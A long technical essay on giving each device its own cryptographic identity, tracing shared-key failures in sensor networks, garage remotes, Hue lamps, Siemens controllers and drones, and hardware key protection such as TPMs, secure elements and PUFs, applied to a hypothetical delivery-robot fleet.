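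*A Practical Study of Transitory Master Key Establishment For Wireless Sensor Networks*, by Deng, Hartung and colleagues, reports tests on Mica motes showing that an experienced attacker could copy a mote's entire memory within about a minute of finding it. LEAP nodes can erase the start-up key before then if set-up takes only seconds. But workers who place nodes by hand over a wide area may need the key to last for tens of minutes, and a node that breaks when it hits the ground may never erase it. With the start-up key from one such node, an attacker can compute every link key in the network, past and future, and add their own nodes. The network is then no more secure than one with a single key. The risk returns whenever the owner adds nodes, because the new ones carry the start-up key.

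Zhu and colleagues later proposed start-up keys valid only for a fixed period, so that a leak exposes only the links made in that period. Deng and colleagues objected that short periods make deployment harder, since a node that misses its slot cannot join. In their design, nodes use the start-up key to prove membership and protect the set-up messages, but derive the link keys from random numbers. A leaked start-up key then exposes only links whose set-up the attacker overheard, though the attacker can still add false nodes.

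A more basic problem for robots is that LEAP assumes nodes stay where they are deployed. Two nodes that first meet after both have erased their start-up keys cannot set up a link, and delivery robots meet this way throughout the day.

### Cloned nodes

An attacker who has read one node's keys can load them into any number of blank nodes and place the copies around the network. Random key rings do not prevent this, because their keys are valid everywhere. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme with several common keys does not resist copying. LEAP resists it better, because after set-up each node accepts only its existing neighbours, so nodes elsewhere reject a copy.

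Clones let an attacker report false readings from many places while spreading the suspicious behaviour so thinly that no single copy stands out. They can also corrupt revocation. Chan and colleagues had suggested letting neighbours expel a misbehaving node by vote, with a threshold of five votes or fewer. Parno, Perrig and Gligor (2005), in *Distributed Detection of Node Replication Attacks in Sensor Networks*, warned that well-placed clones could use such votes to expel honest nodes.

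To find clones, every node can send the base station a list of its neighbours and their positions. If the same node ID appears in two places, somebody has copied that node. This method catches every clone as long as all the reports arrive, but an attacker can defeat it by compromising or jamming the base station, and the nodes nearest the base station drain their batteries relaying everyone else's reports. Having neighbours monitor each other avoids relying on the base station but misses copies that are far apart in the network.

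In Parno and colleagues' scheme for detecting copies of a captured node, each node signs a statement of its position, and its neighbours pass the statement to witnesses chosen at random across the network. A witness that receives two signed statements placing the same node in different locations broadcasts both. Every other node can then check the signatures and cut off all the copies without having to trust the witness.

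The number of witnesses can be small for the same reason that small key rings often overlap. In a network of 10,000 nodes with 100 witnesses for each position, the chance that the witnesses for a node and for its clone have no member in common is about (1-100/10,000)^100, or 37 per cent. One round therefore finds a single clone with a probability of 63 per cent. With two clones, the probability exceeds 95 per cent.

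Each node has to store about 3,700 bytes of other nodes' statements, roughly 90 per cent of a Mica 2 mote's working memory. Total traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes, as fast as if every node broadcast its position to the whole network.

Their second method reduces the traffic. Every node that relays a statement also keeps a copy, so each statement leaves a line of witnesses across the network. If a line from the original crosses a line from the clone, the node at the crossing has both statements. In simulations with five lines from each position, the probability of a crossing was 95 per cent. Traffic grows with n√n, which is a large reduction in a big network, but the memory each node needs still grows with √n. *Localized Multicast*, a later design, reports lower traffic and memory use and a higher probability of detection.

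These protocols assume that nodes know their positions and stay roughly still during each check. For the sake of analysis, Parno and colleagues also assumed that captured nodes keep following the protocol, which favors the defender. The method detects copies by comparing positions, so it misses a thief when only one node with a given identity is active. It would have missed Sabo and colleagues' impostor, which used a drone's key while the real drone was offline, because there would have been no second position to compare.

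### What cheaper public keys changed

Signing all those statements requires public-key cryptography, which researchers had ruled out for sensors only three years earlier. Parno and colleagues could cite a 2004 result in which a Mica 2 generated a key pair in under 34 seconds using elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method with short keys. A newer mote, the Telos, had 10 kilobytes of working memory. Parno and colleagues preferred short public-key signatures to symmetric ones, which needed less computation but were longer, because radio messages used so much energy.

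A node that can run public-key operations has little use for a key ring. With its own private key and certificate, it can set up a link with any other node, including one it first encounters years after deployment. An attacker who captures fifty nodes learns nothing about links between the others, whatever the size of the network, and the owner can revoke one certificate without deleting any other node's keys. Theorists kept working on key rings, and *On resilience and connectivity of secure wireless sensor networks* (2019) derived exact results for Chan and colleagues' scheme 16 years after it appeared. A delivery robot has far more computing power than a mote, so its designer has no good reason to use a key ring.

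But a certificate proves only that its holder has the matching private key, and a captured node has that key. An attacker may not even need to open the node, since holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor produces a false reading with a valid signature. Eschenauer and Gligor saw that keys could not prevent this and suggested comparing readings from sensors that cover the same area, which means buying more sensors. Designers of robot groups later developed this idea into rules for outvoting a member that reports false information.

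The owner cannot revoke a captured node until they know which one it is. Some later systems treat a gap in a node's regular radio signals as a sign of capture, but a flat battery causes a gap too. If a captor can copy a mote's memory in only a minute, as Deng and colleagues found, the captor can put the mote back after a very short silence. Its certificate then stays valid until somebody has a reason to revoke it.

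## From one shared secret to one identity per unit, 2008 to 2022

Sensor-network researchers treated a single network-wide key as the design to avoid, but manufacturers went on putting the same key in many units long afterwards. Between 2008 and 2022, researchers broke three such systems, in garage remotes, light bulbs and factory controllers. Each time, they studied one or a few units and obtained a secret that worked on many others.

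### KeeLoq: a master key in the receiver

Many garage and car remotes use a cipher called KeeLoq. Each press sends a different code, so a thief gains nothing by recording one and playing it back. Every remote has its own key, but owners buy spares, so a receiver has to recognise remotes made after it left the factory. Manufacturers solved this by storing a master secret, the manufacturer key, in their receivers. A receiver can use that key and a remote's serial number to calculate the remote's own key.

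In 2008 a team at Ruhr University Bochum extracted both kinds of key from commercial products by measuring the power that the chips used. The team could copy a remote in its possession after ten measurements. Once it had extracted the manufacturer key from a receiver, it could copy remotes from a distance. Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2009) recalled in *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* that the attack looked almost straightforward in hindsight but took about two years to develop. That effort is easier for an attacker to justify when one manufacturer key compromises every door that depends on it.

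A manufacturer could put a new key in its future receivers, but it could not send one to receivers already installed in garages because they had no network connection.

### Philips Hue: an update key in every lamp

Philips Hue lamps receive software updates by radio. Before installing an update, a lamp uses a secret key to check that it came from Philips and that nobody has altered it. In 2016 Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues showed in *IoT Goes Nuclear* that all lamps of the same model used the same key. They recovered it within a few days, using equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. Because the method was symmetric, they could also use the key from one shop-bought lamp to create updates that every lamp of that model would accept.

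They also found a bug in the safeguard meant to make a lamp ignore a stranger's reset command sent from more than a few centimetres away. When they flew a drone towards an office building where they had installed five lamps, the lamps began to respond while it was still 350 metres away. Combining the two weaknesses would have produced a worm that spread from lamp to lamp. The team tested the two parts separately, on their own lamps, and changed only the software's version label.

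To estimate whether such a worm could cross a city, Ronen and colleagues used percolation theory, which studies when scattered points join into one large cluster. If lamps lie at random over an area A and each can infect others within a distance D, the infection reaches most of the city once the number of lamps exceeds about

1.128 × A / (π × (D/2)²).

For Paris, which covers 105 square kilometres, a range of 100 metres gives a threshold of about 15,000 lamps. The team thought the city had almost certainly passed that number. But Philips engineers told them that the range in a dense city could be less than 30 metres, and at 30 metres the threshold rises to about 168,000. This makes the claim about Paris less certain, but hardly affects the danger to an office district where many lamps are close together.

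Philips learned of the problem in July 2016 and released an update in October that cut the range to a metre or less. By the same formula, a worm would then need about 150 million lamps to cross Paris. Philips rated the risk as low and stressed that nobody had created a virus, in a statement reproduced in Donoff (2016), *Philips Issues Response to Nov. 3rd New York Times Article*. The low rating seems fair for lamps with the update. Zigbee Alliance's *The Alliance Statement on Security* blamed a software bug at one chip supplier and denied any weakness in the Zigbee radio standards that the lamps follow. The bug explains the range but is unrelated to Philips's decision to use one update key per model.

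People could still replace a lamp's software after the range was fixed. Check Point's *The Dark Side of Smart Lighting* describes how the security company's researchers again installed their own software on a Hue lamp, then used the lamp to get into the bridge that connects the lamps to a home network. They reported this in November 2019, and Hue's owner, Signify, patched the bridge. According to TechRepublic's *Smart bulbs have a major security problem*, the researchers had used the earlier lamp exploit, which still worked.

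### Siemens: a private key that was not private to one unit

Siemens SIMATIC S7 controllers are small industrial computers that run machinery in factories and chemical plants. When Siemens redesigned their security in 2013, it chose public-key cryptography but gave every controller in a family the same private key. This lost most of the benefit, since a private key can identify a unit only if no other unit has it.

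*The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs* describes how researchers at the industrial security firm Claroty extracted the key from one controller. They found that some keys covered a single model and others a whole family, such as the S7-1500. An attacker with the right key and network access could obtain what they needed to log in to another controller and take full control of it, whatever protection level its owner had set. The attacker could also decrypt the controller's traffic or impersonate it to the engineers' computers.

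Siemens' *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022) rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and listed seven affected product lines. A public database record, GCVE's *CVE-2022-38465* (2022), lists nine. Siemens replaced the fixed key with a separate password for each controller's confidential data, and with TLS 1.3, a standard protocol for encrypted connections. The change required new software on the controller, and an engineer also had to update the project file that configures the machine and reload it. Siemens planned no fix for one of the product lines. It knew of no attacks that had used the key, but thought them increasingly likely.

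In a bulletin on the flaw, Siemens said that in 2013 there was no practical way to distribute and change keys in industrial control systems, and that it could not justify the extra work for customers. This explanation is partly convincing. In 2009 the IEEE, an engineering organisation that publishes technical standards, had issued a standard for giving each device its own identity, so the idea was available. But plant engineers also needed tools for issuing and renewing certificates, which a standard does not supply. Siemens's decision to keep the fixed key until outsiders extracted it is harder to defend.

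### One private key and two certificates

The IEEE standard, 802.1AR, combines a private key with a certificate for the matching public key and any other certificates needed to check that certificate. Under the current edition, *Secure Device Identity* (2018), a protected module in the device guards the private key. Parrot's *Security* describes this arrangement in a drone, where a secure element holds a certificate and private key unique to that drone.

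A device can have two kinds of certificate. The manufacturer issues an Initial Device Identifier, which shows what the device is and who made it, and the owner can add a Local Device Identifier for use on its own network. Pfaff, in *Secure Device Identity Profile*, notes that only the owner's certificate can include details such as network names and addresses. This makes sense because the manufacturer does not know where the device will be used. The idea has spread to industrial equipment, and OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, part of a standard for connecting industrial machines, requires every device to have the manufacturer's certificate. A revision of IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* was at draft 1.0 in October 2025.

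#### Robot 217 from the factory to its first connection

Robot 217 might acquire its identity as follows.

1. On the production line, the robot's security chip generates a random private key and gives the factory only the public key. If a factory computer generated the keys instead, anyone who copied its files could impersonate every robot it had served.
2. The manufacturer signs a certificate linking that public key to serial number 217 and loads it into the robot. It also loads the public key with which the robot will check software updates.
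3. When the delivery company buys 500 robots, the manufacturer sends it their serial numbers. Without this list, the company might accept any robot from the same manufacturer, including one that a thief bought.
4. At the depot, the robot contacts the company's enrolment server and presents its certificate. The server checks the manufacturer's signature, finds 217 on the list and sends a random number for the robot to sign. A correct signature shows that the robot has the private key and that nobody is replaying an old recording.
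5. The robot checks that it has reached its real owner, for example by means of a statement from the manufacturer that names the buyer. Otherwise somebody with a false enrolment server could take over new robots.
6. The robot generates another private key, and the company signs an operational certificate for it. This might name the depot and the robot's job, and expire after 30 days.
7. The robot connects to the fleet server. They check each other's certificates and agree on a fresh key for that conversation.

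From then on, the robot uses the manufacturer's certificate only when it needs to enrol again. The company can cancel the operational certificate without asking the manufacturer, or delete it before selling the robot. If somebody steals robot 217, the company has to cancel its operational certificate and also remove the robot from the enrolment list. While 217 is still on that list, the thief can use the manufacturer's certificate and its private key to enrol the robot again and receive a new operational certificate.

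The company must also guard the key it uses to sign certificates. HERE's *Key Management*, written for customers of a service that sends software to vehicles, warned that the service signed certificates by default. An attacker who took over a customer's account could therefore add their own devices and send malicious updates to the customer's vehicles. HERE advised customers to run their own certificate system instead.

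### Cheaper ways to give each unit a secret

Certificates need a processor that can handle public-key operations and a system for issuing and renewing them. Some manufacturers avoid both by deriving each unit's key from a master key and a serial number, much as LEAP nodes derived theirs from the start-up key. Robot 217's key is K = F(M, 217), where M is the master key and F is a one-way function. The robot stores only K, and a thief who extracts it cannot calculate M from it. Headquarters doesn't need to store all 500 keys because it can recalculate any of them from M.

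This works well as long as M stays off the robots. KeeLoq failed because every receiver contained M, which it needed to recognise new remotes. Robot designers will be tempted to do the same once two robots need to recognise each other without contacting headquarters. F also has to remain secure when people analyse it. Immobilisers are circuits that stop an engine from starting without the right key. Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues recovered the derivation methods that Toyota, Kia and Hyundai used for them and analysed the methods' weaknesses. A designer should assume that an adversary knows F and make sure that M is long and random.

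A manufacturer can also load every robot with the same enrolment credential, which each robot exchanges for its own certificate on first use. This is convenient because every robot leaves the factory with identical software, but it is safe only if the shared credential can do nothing except request enrolment. Even then, someone who extracts the credential can request certificates for robots that do not exist, so the server has to check each request against the list of robots the company bought and refuse any serial number that has already enrolled.

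The Hue lamps shared a master key with every other product certified under their lighting standard, regardless of manufacturer, and that key was leaked in 2015. It was meant only to encrypt a home's network key while the network key was being sent to a new lamp. After the leak, anyone eavesdropping when a lamp joined could recover the home's network key. A new device that generates its own private key and sends out only the public one transmits no secret for an eavesdropper to intercept.

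The table shows what each design means for the 500-robot fleet if a thief extracts everything that robot 217 holds.

| Design | Robots the thief can impersonate | What headquarters has to guard |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all | All 500 | The shared key, which is also in every robot |
| Derived keys, with the master key in every robot | All 500 | The master key, which is also in every robot |
| Derived keys, with the master key only at headquarters | Robot 217 | The master key |
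| Shared enrolment credential, then a certificate for each robot | Robot 217, plus invented robots if the server does not check its list | The certificate-signing key and the list |
| Manufacturer's and owner's certificates | Robot 217 | The certificate-signing keys |

Derived keys and certificates give similar protection against the theft of a robot, but certificates can protect the fleet better if someone breaks into a server. A server that checks derived keys needs either the master key M or a copy of every robot's key, so an intruder could impersonate the whole fleet. Checking certificates requires only public keys, and the company can keep the signing key on another machine.

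### How a drone's key becomes a fleet key

Operators might not give each unit its own key, even if the product allows it. MAVLink, a protocol that many drones use to communicate with their ground stations, has supported signed messages since version 2. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* says that both ends of a link store the same 32-byte secret key. The sender applies the standard hash function SHA-256 to the key, the message, a link number and a timestamp, then attaches the first 48 bits of the result. The receiver repeats the calculation to check the message. Because each timestamp must be later than the last, an attacker cannot simply replay an old command.

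The MAVLink protocol doesn't require drones to share a key, but the usual C and Python libraries support only one key per link. If a ground station controls 20 drones over a single radio link, all 20 need the same key unless somebody writes better key handling. MAVLink also lets an operator create a key by typing a phrase, and it is tempting to reuse one phrase for all 20. Mission Planner, the ground-control program covered in ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, makes separate keys easier to use by keeping a list of keys and looking for the right one when it connects. The operator can create a new key for each drone, but can also select the same key for all of them.

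The choice matters because the key is easy to extract. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, a guide to a widely used open-source autopilot, PX4 stores the key in a file on the drone's memory card, where anyone who has the card can read it. A thief can use a drone's own key to impersonate that drone to the ground station, but if all 20 drones share a key, the thief can command the other 19 when in radio range. PX4 cannot change keys automatically and rejects key changes while a drone's motors are armed, so drones in the air stay exposed until they land and someone gives each a new key.

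Operators also have to set the first key before they use a drone on an open network. Until then, PX4 accepts a key from anyone who can reach the drone, and a stranger who sets one locks out the owner.

Most operators seem to skip signing. A speaker at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) argued that almost no real PX4 fleet turns it on, because there are no production-ready tools for distributing, changing and revoking keys across dozens of aircraft. Siemens had given much the same reason for its fixed key in 2013. A fleet can protect its links in other ways, such as encrypted radios, but these also need keys, and an operator can just as easily put the same key in every radio.

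### Keys that check updates and keys that sign them

Robots only need to recognise genuine updates, not produce them. The key in a Hue lamp could do both, whereas a robot that checks public-key signatures holds no key that could forge an update. Even if a thief replaces the public key in the stolen robot, the other 499 robots will still reject a forged update.

Ronen and colleagues suggested either signing updates or giving each lamp its own symmetric key. Separate keys would have stopped their worm, because an infected lamp would not have the key needed to encrypt software for its neighbour. But the manufacturer would have to prepare each update separately for every lamp, whereas one signed file works for all of them. They noted that some signature methods run even on cheap 8-bit processors, so cost is a weak reason to leave signatures out of a robot. A manufacturer may still encrypt its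 updates under a shared key to hide the code. If that key leaks, a competitor can read the software, but nobody can change it without the signing key.

The HSM that guards the signing key at headquarters does not check whether an update is malicious, so the company should require at least two people to approve each signature. It also needs to know who else can sign. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes drones that run only software signed with their owner's private key, but the ArduPilot project keeps its own private key so that a senior developer can rescue a locked vehicle. This is useful after a mistake, but an owner who relies on this rescue service also depends on how well ArduPilot guards that key.

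### What ETSI EN 303 645 requires

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has turned several of these lessons into requirements for consumer devices, which include robot vacuums but not factory robots. The latest version of its standard, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (V3.1.3), was published in September 2024. Provision 5.4-3, as reproduced by the security-testing firm jtsec, reads: "Hard-coded critical security parameters in device software source code shall not be used." Critical security parameters are keys, passwords and similar secrets.

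That rule alone leaves a gap. Claroty's researchers did not find the Siemens private key in the software files they examined, and had to extract it from a controller. A manufacturer could remove a key from its source code, load the same key into every unit on the production line, and arguably comply. Provision 5.4-4 closes the gap for the most important uses by requiring that secrets protecting software updates, or communication with the manufacturer's services, be "unique per device". The manufacturer must also generate them in a way that makes automated attacks on a class of devices harder. The Zephyr Project, which develops an operating system for small devices, reproduces ETSI's definition of the phrase: "unique for each individual device of a given product class or type".

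The Hue update key would fail provision 5.4-4. The provision covers only secrets, so every robot could use the same public key to check updates without violating it. If a device has its own permanent identity for security purposes, provision 5.4-2 requires that identity to resist physical, electrical and software tampering.

### Flaws that separate keys do not fix

Claroty's researchers extracted the Siemens key using an earlier software flaw that let them run their own code on a controller. If each controller had its own private key, the extracted key would have been useless elsewhere, but an attacker could still have used the flaw against every unpatched controller within reach. The bug that let strangers reset Hue lamps from a distance did not depend on the shared keys either, so separate keys would have stopped the malicious updates but not the resets.

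Some shared flaws are in the hardware, so no update can fix them. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* describes one in the root of trust of more than 100 Siemens products. The firm's recommendations included encrypting each controller's software with a key generated on that controller. An attacker would then have to extract a different key from each controller, although the same method would still work on all of them.

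## Hardware that guards keys, 2009 to 2026

Giving each robot its own key limits what a thief gains by extracting one, but it doesn't make extraction harder. On a PX4 drone, the signing key is in a file on the memory card. Computer makers had long dealt with stolen laptops, and one of their answers was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose specification became an international standard in 2009. Some robot makers have adopted it, including Boston Dynamics for its four-legged Spot.

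### How a robot unlocks itself with nobody present

A laptop can compute its disk key from a passphrase its owner types, but robot 217 may have to restart on a pavement after a flat battery, with nobody there to type one. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes how a TPM lets a PC unlock its disk unaided, and the same process could work in robot 217.

1. The processor runs a small program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
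2. That program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks its successor in the same way. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. Before a program runs, its predecessor also computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and sends the hash to the TPM. This is called measurement.
4. The TPM combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers, which starts at zero.
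5. The start-up software requests the disk key. The company has previously "sealed" this key, which means that the TPM encrypted it and tied it to the register values that a correct start produces. The TPM releases the key only if the current values match.
6. The robot decrypts its disk, starts its normal software and connects to the fleet server.

The rule in step 4 is

new value = H(old value, measurement),

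where H is a one-way hash function. If the robot runs programs with hashes a, b and c, the register ends at H(H(H(0, a), b), c). A thief who replaces the second program changes the final value, and no program that runs later can restore the right one. Only a restart of the TPM resets the register.

Secure boot and measurement catch different problems. An old version of the robot's software with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so it may pass secure boot, but its hash differs from that of the current version, so the TPM does not release the disk key.

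If a thief moves robot 217's disk to another computer, the disk stays encrypted. If they change the start-up software, the measurements no longer match. But if they switch the robot on, it will unlock its disk as usual. The key is then in working memory, and the thief faces only the running software's defenses, such as its login prompt. Jacob and colleagues note that memory chips can keep their contents for seconds to minutes after power-off, which is one reason to encrypt memory as well.

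Laptop owners can close much of this gap with a PIN, because a TPM limits guessing. After 32 wrong attempts, Windows allows one try every ten minutes, so trying every four-digit PIN would take about 69 days. A robot could get a similar secret from a server at the depot each time it starts, and the server could withhold it from a stolen unit. But a robot that restarted outside network coverage would stay locked until somebody fetched it.

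A software update changes the measurements, so the company has to seal the disk key to the new values before the robot restarts. If the measurements on a Windows laptop don't match the sealed values, the owner can type in a recovery key. If the same mismatch occurred on 500 robots, a technician would have to visit each one, which is a good reason to try each update on a few robots first.

### Secure elements and keys made from chip irregularities

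A TPM has to send the disk key to the main processor, which decrypts the disk. An identity key can stay inside its chip, so designers often put it in a secure element. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers try to limit secure elements to a few jobs, such as generating keys, storing them and signing with them. This leaves fewer places for mistakes and makes the design easier to audit.

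A secure element stores its key permanently, whereas a physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that lets a device recreate a secret each time it needs one. A program feeds a number into the circuit, and the chip's manufacturing variations determine the output.

PUF outputs are slightly noisy, and one wrong bit would ruin a key, so a method called a fuzzy extractor corrects the errors. Suppose a chip's output is 10110 and the robot needs to recover the secret bit 1. At the factory, the robot writes the secret bit five times, as 11111, and marks the positions where this differs from the output, which gives 01001. It stores only these marks, known as helper data. Months later the chip produces 10100, with one bit wrong. Flipping the marked positions gives 11101, and the majority is still 1. The marks alone don't reveal the secret bit to a thief, because a secret bit of 0 and an output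 of 01001 would have produced the same marks. Real designs use longer outputs and more efficient codes.

The quantum-resilient drone scheme that Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar published in November 2026 encrypts each drone's private key with a secret made this way. The drone stores the encrypted key and the helper data but erases the secret, which it can rebuild in about 4 milliseconds. Someone who copies the drone's storage to another machine cannot decrypt the key there.

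"Unclonable" means that nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same irregularities. But some PUFs accept many different inputs, and an attacker who collects enough input-output pairs can train a machine-learning model to predict the other outputs. The drone scheme scrambles the inputs so that an eavesdropper can't collect useful pairs. This doesn't stop a captor, who can run the circuit on inputs of their own.

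### Tamper sensors and FIPS 140-3

Tamper response adds sensors that detect, for example, an opened cover or an abnormal voltage, and a circuit that erases the keys when a sensor trips. FIPS 140-3, the US government's 2019 standard for cryptographic modules, has four levels of physical protection.

| Level | Main physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
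| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, plus erasure of unencrypted keys when somebody opens a cover or door |
| 4 | A sensing envelope around the whole module that triggers erasure if anyone breaks through it, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 3 is the lowest level that requires automatic zeroization, and only for modules with a cover or door. A chip in a solid block of resin can meet level 3 without erasing anything, so a buyer who wants zeroization should ask for it specifically.

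A thief doesn't care about leaving marks, but the seals at level 2 can still help if robot 217 vanishes for an hour and then turns up at its dock. A technician who finds a broken seal has a reason to revoke the robot's credentials.

Tamper sensors have to work while the robot is switched off, so they need their own battery. If that battery also powers the memory holding the keys, a robot stored too long will lose them and have to re-enrol. Sensitive detectors also cause false alarms in a machine that bumps into kerbs. If each of the 500 robots had one false alarm a year, the depot would have to re-enrol about ten robots a week.

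### Copying a key and using it

Makers of secure elements promise that nobody can copy a key out of the chip. Stopping a captor from using the key is a separate protection, which many chips don't provide. A simple secure element signs whatever the main processor sends it, including the random number the fleet server uses to check the robot's identity.

Preventing copying is still worthwhile. A thief who copies a key can load it into several machines, sell it, and return the robot before anyone notices the robot is missing. Without a copy, the thief has to keep the robot's chip powered and connected, and loses the use of the robot's identity when somebody recovers the robot.

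Designers can make a captured robot's key harder to use by sealing it in a TPM, so that it works only after the robot boots approved software. The thief then has to defeat the boot checks or find a flaw in that software. Zeroization, which erases the key, protects against both copying and use.

The November 2026 drone scheme shows how easy it is to mix up the two protections. Its designers checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for possible attacks, and it found none. However, their model assumed that an adversary could not run the PUF, and they concede in a separate discussion that a captor can. The formal result therefore covers eavesdroppers and forgers, while protection against a captor still depends on revocation. The model also lets the ground station run the drone's PUF, which is impossible in practice, so the protocol probably needs more work before anyone can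 build it.

### What researchers have extracted

#### Starlink terminals, 2022

*Glitched on Earth by Humans*, which Wouters presented at a security conference in August 2022, showed that he could run his own software on a Starlink user terminal, the dish that connects a customer to SpaceX's satellites. According to Fortune (2022), his homemade device cost $25. Developing it took laboratory equipment and a lot of time, and early tests took many hours to produce one good attempt. SpaceX issued an update that made the attack harder, but he adapted the device. SecureWorld (2022) reported that SpaceX could remove the underlying flaw only with a new version of the main chip, so every existing terminal was vulnerable.

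The terminal also contained a secure element. Wouters did not report extracting its key, but he adapted a networking library to work with the chip, apparently so that his own software could authenticate as the terminal. If so, he could use the terminal's identity without a copy of its key. He also wrote a script to download SpaceX's latest software updates.

#### AMD's built-in TPM, 2023

A TPM can be a separate chip or software running in a protected part of the main processor. Separate chips resist tampering better, but attackers have intercepted secrets on the wiring between the chip and the processor. A software TPM has no exposed wiring, but it is only as secure as the protected area it runs in.

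Jacob and colleagues defeated that protection in AMD processors with about $195 of equipment and two to three hours of access. They could extract every key that the TPM had sealed, whatever measurements or PIN the owner had required. They confirmed the attack on three processors and published their tools. The secret they extracted differs in each processor, so an attacker has to repeat the work on every machine.

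With Microsoft's disk encryption, a strong PIN still protected the data after the TPM was broken, because decryption also depended on the PIN. With a simpler Linux set-up, breaking the TPM exposed the whole disk despite the PIN. A robot that unlocks itself using only its TPM has no PIN to protect its data if the TPM is broken.

#### Infineon secure elements, 2024

Roche extracted a private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token built around a secure element from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips. His equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for an oscilloscope, though he was confident a cheaper one would have been enough. He needed a few minutes of measurements on the opened token and then about 24 hours of computation, which he thought further engineering could cut to under an hour. The research took two years. In 2021 his company, NinjaLab, had reported a comparable attack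 on an older NXP chip, but that attack required about ten hours with the device.

The Infineon flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at high security levels. NinjaLab lists Infineon's TPMs among the affected products. Infineon wrote a patch, and Yubico had already switched new YubiKeys to its own cryptographic software. But owners can't update a YubiKey's software, so older ones keep the flaw. A robot designer should check whether the maker can update a secure element after sale, and should not treat certification as proof that nobody will ever extract the element's keys.

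#### Confidential computing, 2025

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program even from the people who run the server. The processor isolates the program, encrypts its memory and signs an attestation that it has done so. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with fully trusted, up-to-date status. They could then sign false attestations for programs running with no protection. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on a recent AMD server.

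Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reproduces an account in which the attack takes three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the server's owner normally has. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope, while Schneier on Security argues that physical access is exactly what this technology is supposed to protect against. The two companies tell customers to rely on the data centre for physical security, but many customers use the technology so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the server. The dispute hardly matters for robots, because protection that depends on a locked building will not work on a pavement. Some services now accept only listed processors in known, secure locations. A delivery company could do this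 for its depot servers but not for its robots.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose validating computers all kept the same master key in protected memory. They extracted a private key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. If a fleet stores one shared secret in 500 good chips, a thief can get it by breaking any one of them.

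#### Nvidia Jetson, 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers that run AI models in many robots and drones. In September 2026, Kaiser, a researcher at the security firm ONEKEY, reported in *Security Advisory* that someone with physical access to a Jetson Xavier, Orin or Thor could obtain the key to its encrypted disk. Secure boot did not prevent this because the flaw was in Nvidia's own trusted start-up software. Kaiser does not give an equipment cost, but the attack exploits a software bug and does not involve opening a chip.

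ONEKEY reported the flaw to Nvidia on 20 May and published it on 3 September. By then Nvidia had fixed every major software branch except the one for the Jetson T5000 and T4000. Kaiser considered the overall design sound. He advised installing the fix or, failing that, restricting access to the start-up settings. Owners who expect skilled attackers should also replace Nvidia's default hardware key with their own.

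Earlier warnings included a Jetson start-up flaw that required physical access, which heise's *AI platforms* covered in February 2025, and another described in NIST's *CVE-2026-24154*. A third flaw may matter more to fleet owners. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026), an insecure default could expose encrypted data "across devices sharing the same machine ID". Companies often prepare one robot's disk and copy it to the rest, which can give them all the same ID. Nvidia has fixed the flaw, but fleet owners should still make sure that every robot generates its own ID and keys when it first starts.

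| Target | Equipment cost | Time with the unit | Key copied out? | Reach beyond that unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink terminal, 2022 | $25 for the final device | Many hours in early tests | None reported | None shown |
| AMD built-in TPM, 2023 | About $195 | 2 to 3 hours | Yes | None, unless a sealed key is shared |
| Infineon secure element, 2024 | About €10,000 | A few minutes, then 24 hours of computation | Yes | None, unless the key is shared |
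| Intel and AMD servers, 2025 | Under $1,000 | About 3 minutes | Yes | False attestations, and one network's master key |
| Jetson disk encryption, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | None, unless the key is shared |

The prices exclude the researchers' time, and the attacks had different aims, so the table can't be used to rank the products by security. But three of the five attacks used equipment that costs less than many of the robots a thief might steal.

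### Why SpaceX keeps secure boot

In its response to Wouters's work, SpaceX's Starlink said that an attacker with persistent, invasive physical access will eventually defeat secure boot on their own device. Starlink sells terminals to anyone who pays, so it assumes that some buyers want to attack the network.

Starlink considers secure boot most important on equipment that is expensive and hard to reach, such as its satellites. On customers' terminals, it still helps against attacks over the internet, which owners may not notice and an intruder can repeat on many terminals. Secure boot makes it harder for the intruder to keep control after a restart. It also detects accidental damage to the software.

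SpaceX relies on other measures when an attacker has a terminal. Each terminal has its own identity, and outsiders should be unable to create a new one and should find an existing one hard to copy. SpaceX can revoke a terminal's identity, which later mattered when Ukraine restricted service to approved terminals. The company expects that someone who captures a terminal can act as that terminal, so it limits what any terminal may do.

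SpaceX had an obvious interest in making the flaw look minor, but Wouters also called the terminal well designed and said that full control of one did not immediately lead to an attack that scales. He said less about the internal network that the terminal let him reach, and suggested that others explore it. SpaceX's assurance that a compromised terminal cannot exploit other terminals or satellites therefore rests largely on its own assessment.

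### What the extra cost and delay are worth

Makers of these products argue that difficult attacks deter most criminals. In heise's *Yubikey cloning attack*, Yubico points out that an attacker needs the token, special equipment and knowledge of the target accounts. The flaw received a severity score of 4.9 out of 10. Roche still thought people were safer using the affected tokens than using no token.

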